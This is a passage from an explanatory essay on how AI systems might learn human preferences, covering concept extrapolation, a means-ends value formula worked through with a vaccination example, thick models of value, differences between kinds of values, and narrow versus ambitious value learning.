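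The result depends on how the learner assigns weights, and Armstrong acknowledges many ways to do this. Armstrong aims for an adequate combination that avoids disasters, and so prefers to speak of constructing a person's preferences, not discovering them. The learner also has to identify mental models inside a brain, which nobody can yet do in general. Asking people about imagined situations is easier, but a long series of questions can create new preferences, so Armstrong proposes short questions that disturb the person's thinking as little as possible. Steiner mainly objects that the plan relies too much on hand-designed features and steps. In image recognition, much larger models with almost no hand-designed features worked better. Steiner also doubts that a learner can rely on meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if followed.

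### When concepts come apart

A preference can also stop making sense because the world changes. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. This definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together. Heart transplants separated them, so a police robot using the old definition would now arrest transplant surgeons. The paper calls this problem model splintering. Its remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend a concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

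Confounded examples cause the same trouble in machine learning. A program that learns to tell wolves on snow from foxes on grass may have learned only to tell white from green. Another program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays was detecting the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. Somebody knew which distinction mattered in those cases, but perhaps nobody does when a preference is changing. Suppose a hospital gives our patient a chatbot that patiently explains every option, while the surgeon hardly speaks to her. She used to get information, attention and a say in the decision from the same person, so she may never have had to ask herself which she cared about.

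Armstrong suggests that the learner consider all the simple ways of extending a preference to a new situation. If they agree, it can carry on, and if they disagree, it should ask or act cautiously. Armstrong also separates gaps in the learner's knowledge from gaps in the preference itself. More questions can fill the first kind, but the learner needs some way of resolving the ambiguity in the second, because the person has no answer ready. Neither proposal specifies exactly which extensions count as simple or how to tell whether one has preserved a concept's meaning, so people still have to judge both.

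### Means and ends

De Font-Reaulx is more optimistic because preferences at different levels explain one another. In one example, Miriam wants a vaccination because she doesn't want flu. Both descriptions of what she wants are true, so the learner doesn't have to choose between them. It can use the connection to infer preferences it has never observed, and so solve the value generalisation problem. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion would threaten things that nearly everyone values, such as health.

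The value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus its effects on other outcomes:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

In a simplified version, which we can rearrange slightly, the impact on an outcome $x$ is

$$\text{Impact}(o, x) = \big(V(x) - V(\neg x)\big)\big(P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \neg o)\big)$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs about what $o$ would cause. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0. If she believes that vaccination reduces her risk from 30% to 10%, its impact is $-10 \times (0.1 - 0.3) = 2$. If a sore arm costs her 0.5, vaccination is worth 1.5 overall. If she is already immune, the impact is zero and only the sore arm remains, so she should stay at home.

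To make such predictions, the learner needs to know Miriam's basic values and her beliefs. Her choice to get vaccinated does not reveal either by itself. The table leaves out the sore arm and shows three versions of Miriam who value vaccination equally. They differ in how much they value a nasal spray, though all three know it reduces the risk by 10 percentage points.

| Value of having flu | Reduction she expects from vaccination | Value of vaccination | Value of the spray |
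|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 50 points | 2 | 0.4 |
| −10 | 20 points | 2 | 1 |
| −20 | 10 points | 2 | 2 |

If the spray is unpleasant enough to lower the value of accepting it by 0.7, the first Miriam refuses it and the others accept. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general result from economics. Choices reveal only differences between the total values of actions, and these differences don't identify a person's rewards, beliefs and patience without further restrictions. Biases cause a similar ambiguity. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a biased user and an unbiased user in a rescaled environment who look identical to a passive observer.

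Knowing one part makes the others easier to infer. The learner could ask Miriam how well she thinks the vaccine works, or offer her choices with stated risks. For basic values, it can often rely on what most people care about, which is why the scorpion is an easy case. Our patient's wish for control is harder. She might give up control to a doctor who knows more if she wants it only as a means to good treatment, but she might keep it if she values it for its own sake. The fertility patients were more willing to let a doctor decide about chest pain, which suggests that control was partly a means for many of them.

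False beliefs raise a problem that more data can't solve. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who smokes only because of a false belief that smoking is harmless. This person wants both cigarettes and good health. Even an assistant that understood both preferences perfectly would still need to know which one to serve, and De Font-Reaulx leaves that question open.

### Reasons, norms and kinds of value

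A single number for each outcome may still leave out too much. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference ranks two options but doesn't include the reasons for the ranking. People construct preferences from richer concepts, such as health, honesty or beauty, and a learner needs these concepts to predict choices in a new situation. They propose modelling a decision in three steps: evaluate, commensurate, decide. Our patient would evaluate two cardiologists separately for skill, clarity and respect for her wishes, weigh these against one another as far as she can, and then choose.

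How people weigh their values may depend on the situation, and sometimes they may be unable to weigh them at all. Someone choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a secure country without political freedom may prefer neither, yet not find them equally good. De Font-Reaulx's formula would still give each country a number. For this reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that learning a reward function suits narrow tasks, in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. In broader roles, they want AI systems to follow norms that the people affected have agreed on. An assistant might then have to make sure that our patient understands the risks of an operation, even if her record suggests that she dislikes long explanations.

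The evidence for this approach is still thin. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues review many fields and set out a research agenda, but they don't test the three-step model. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) defends similar "thick models of value" and acknowledges that they are mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that language models can supply much of the meaning of concepts such as honesty. But a learner can understand a concept without knowing who cares about it. In the Deep Value Benchmark, language models could apply a value when it was named, but they usually didn't follow it when they had to infer it from the user's choices alone.

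The best level may also differ between one person's values. In *The heterogeneity of human value types*, Geoffrey Miller compares a taste for a flavour of jelly bean with a Muslim's taboo against eating pork. A learner may be able to infer little from such a taste except which sweets the person likes, and people readily trade it for something else. The taboo applies to any food that contains pork, including sweets made with pork gelatine, and a discount won't change it. Three vegans may also order the same lunch for different reasons, one for health, one for ethics and one because of an allergy. Curing the allergy would change only the third vegan's order, and perhaps only the ethical vegan would also refuse leather shoes.

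Miller lists other differences between values that could help a learner. Some values reveal more about a person's other values, attract more public posturing, run more strongly in families, spread differently through a culture, or change more with age. Miller also considers the objection that a powerful system could discover all this from enough data, without help from psychology. That may be possible in principle, but people would still need a way to check its findings.

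Miller doesn't measure how much these differences would improve predictions, but a hierarchical model could test the idea. The parameter $\alpha$ in the marble example measures how strongly one choice predicts the next. A learner could use many people's records to estimate a separate $\alpha$ for each kind of value, then generalise widely from one person's religious rule and cautiously from one order of jelly beans. If the separate estimates didn't predict new choices better than a single shared $\alpha$, the distinction would matter less than Miller thinks.

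### Does the right level depend on the decision?

Many learners don't need to describe everything a person wants. In *What is narrow value learning?*, Rohin Shah distinguishes ambitious value learning, which looks for the standards by which people would judge any situation, from narrow value learning, which aims only for good behaviour in a limited domain. A narrow learner can imitate people, or it can outperform them by learning from their judgements, since people can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce themselves. Shah notes that nearly all work on preference learning has been narrow.

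In a narrow domain, a learner can often leave the level undecided. Suppose the assistant can't tell whether our patient likes explanations or wants control. If one cardiologist explains everything and leaves the decisions to her, and another does neither, the assistant can recommend the first either way. The difference matters only if she has to choose between a doctor who explains but decides himself and one who explains briefly but lets her decide. For a first appointment, the assistant can ask her or let her try one of them. Helping her choose a care home is different, because a mistake would be harder to undo and her taste in explanations may be a poor guide to which home she would prefer.

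A system that makes all kinds of decisions can't avoid the question so easily, because descriptions at different levels will sometimes disagree badly. Steiner gives the example of ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine score a strange meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth scores it at 1,000. The average is 101.8, so a learner that averages would choose it over a meal that every model scores at 9. Steiner argues that simple averaging would be right if one model were true and the only uncertainty were which one. Since none is, Steiner recommends giving more weight to the pessimistic models where reasonable descriptions disagree. A learner that assumes one level is true could also favor the pessimistic models if it allows for the chance that a score of 1,000 is a mistake.

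The level can depend on the decision without being arbitrary. "She likes family doctors" is a poor guide to choosing a cardiologist, whatever wants ultimately are, and our patient can say so. But she may not yet have a view about who should decide for her if she can no longer decide for herself, and her answer may depend on how the assistant asks. In that case the assistant can't infer an answer from her past choices, so it could explain what each arrangement would mean for her and give her time to decide.
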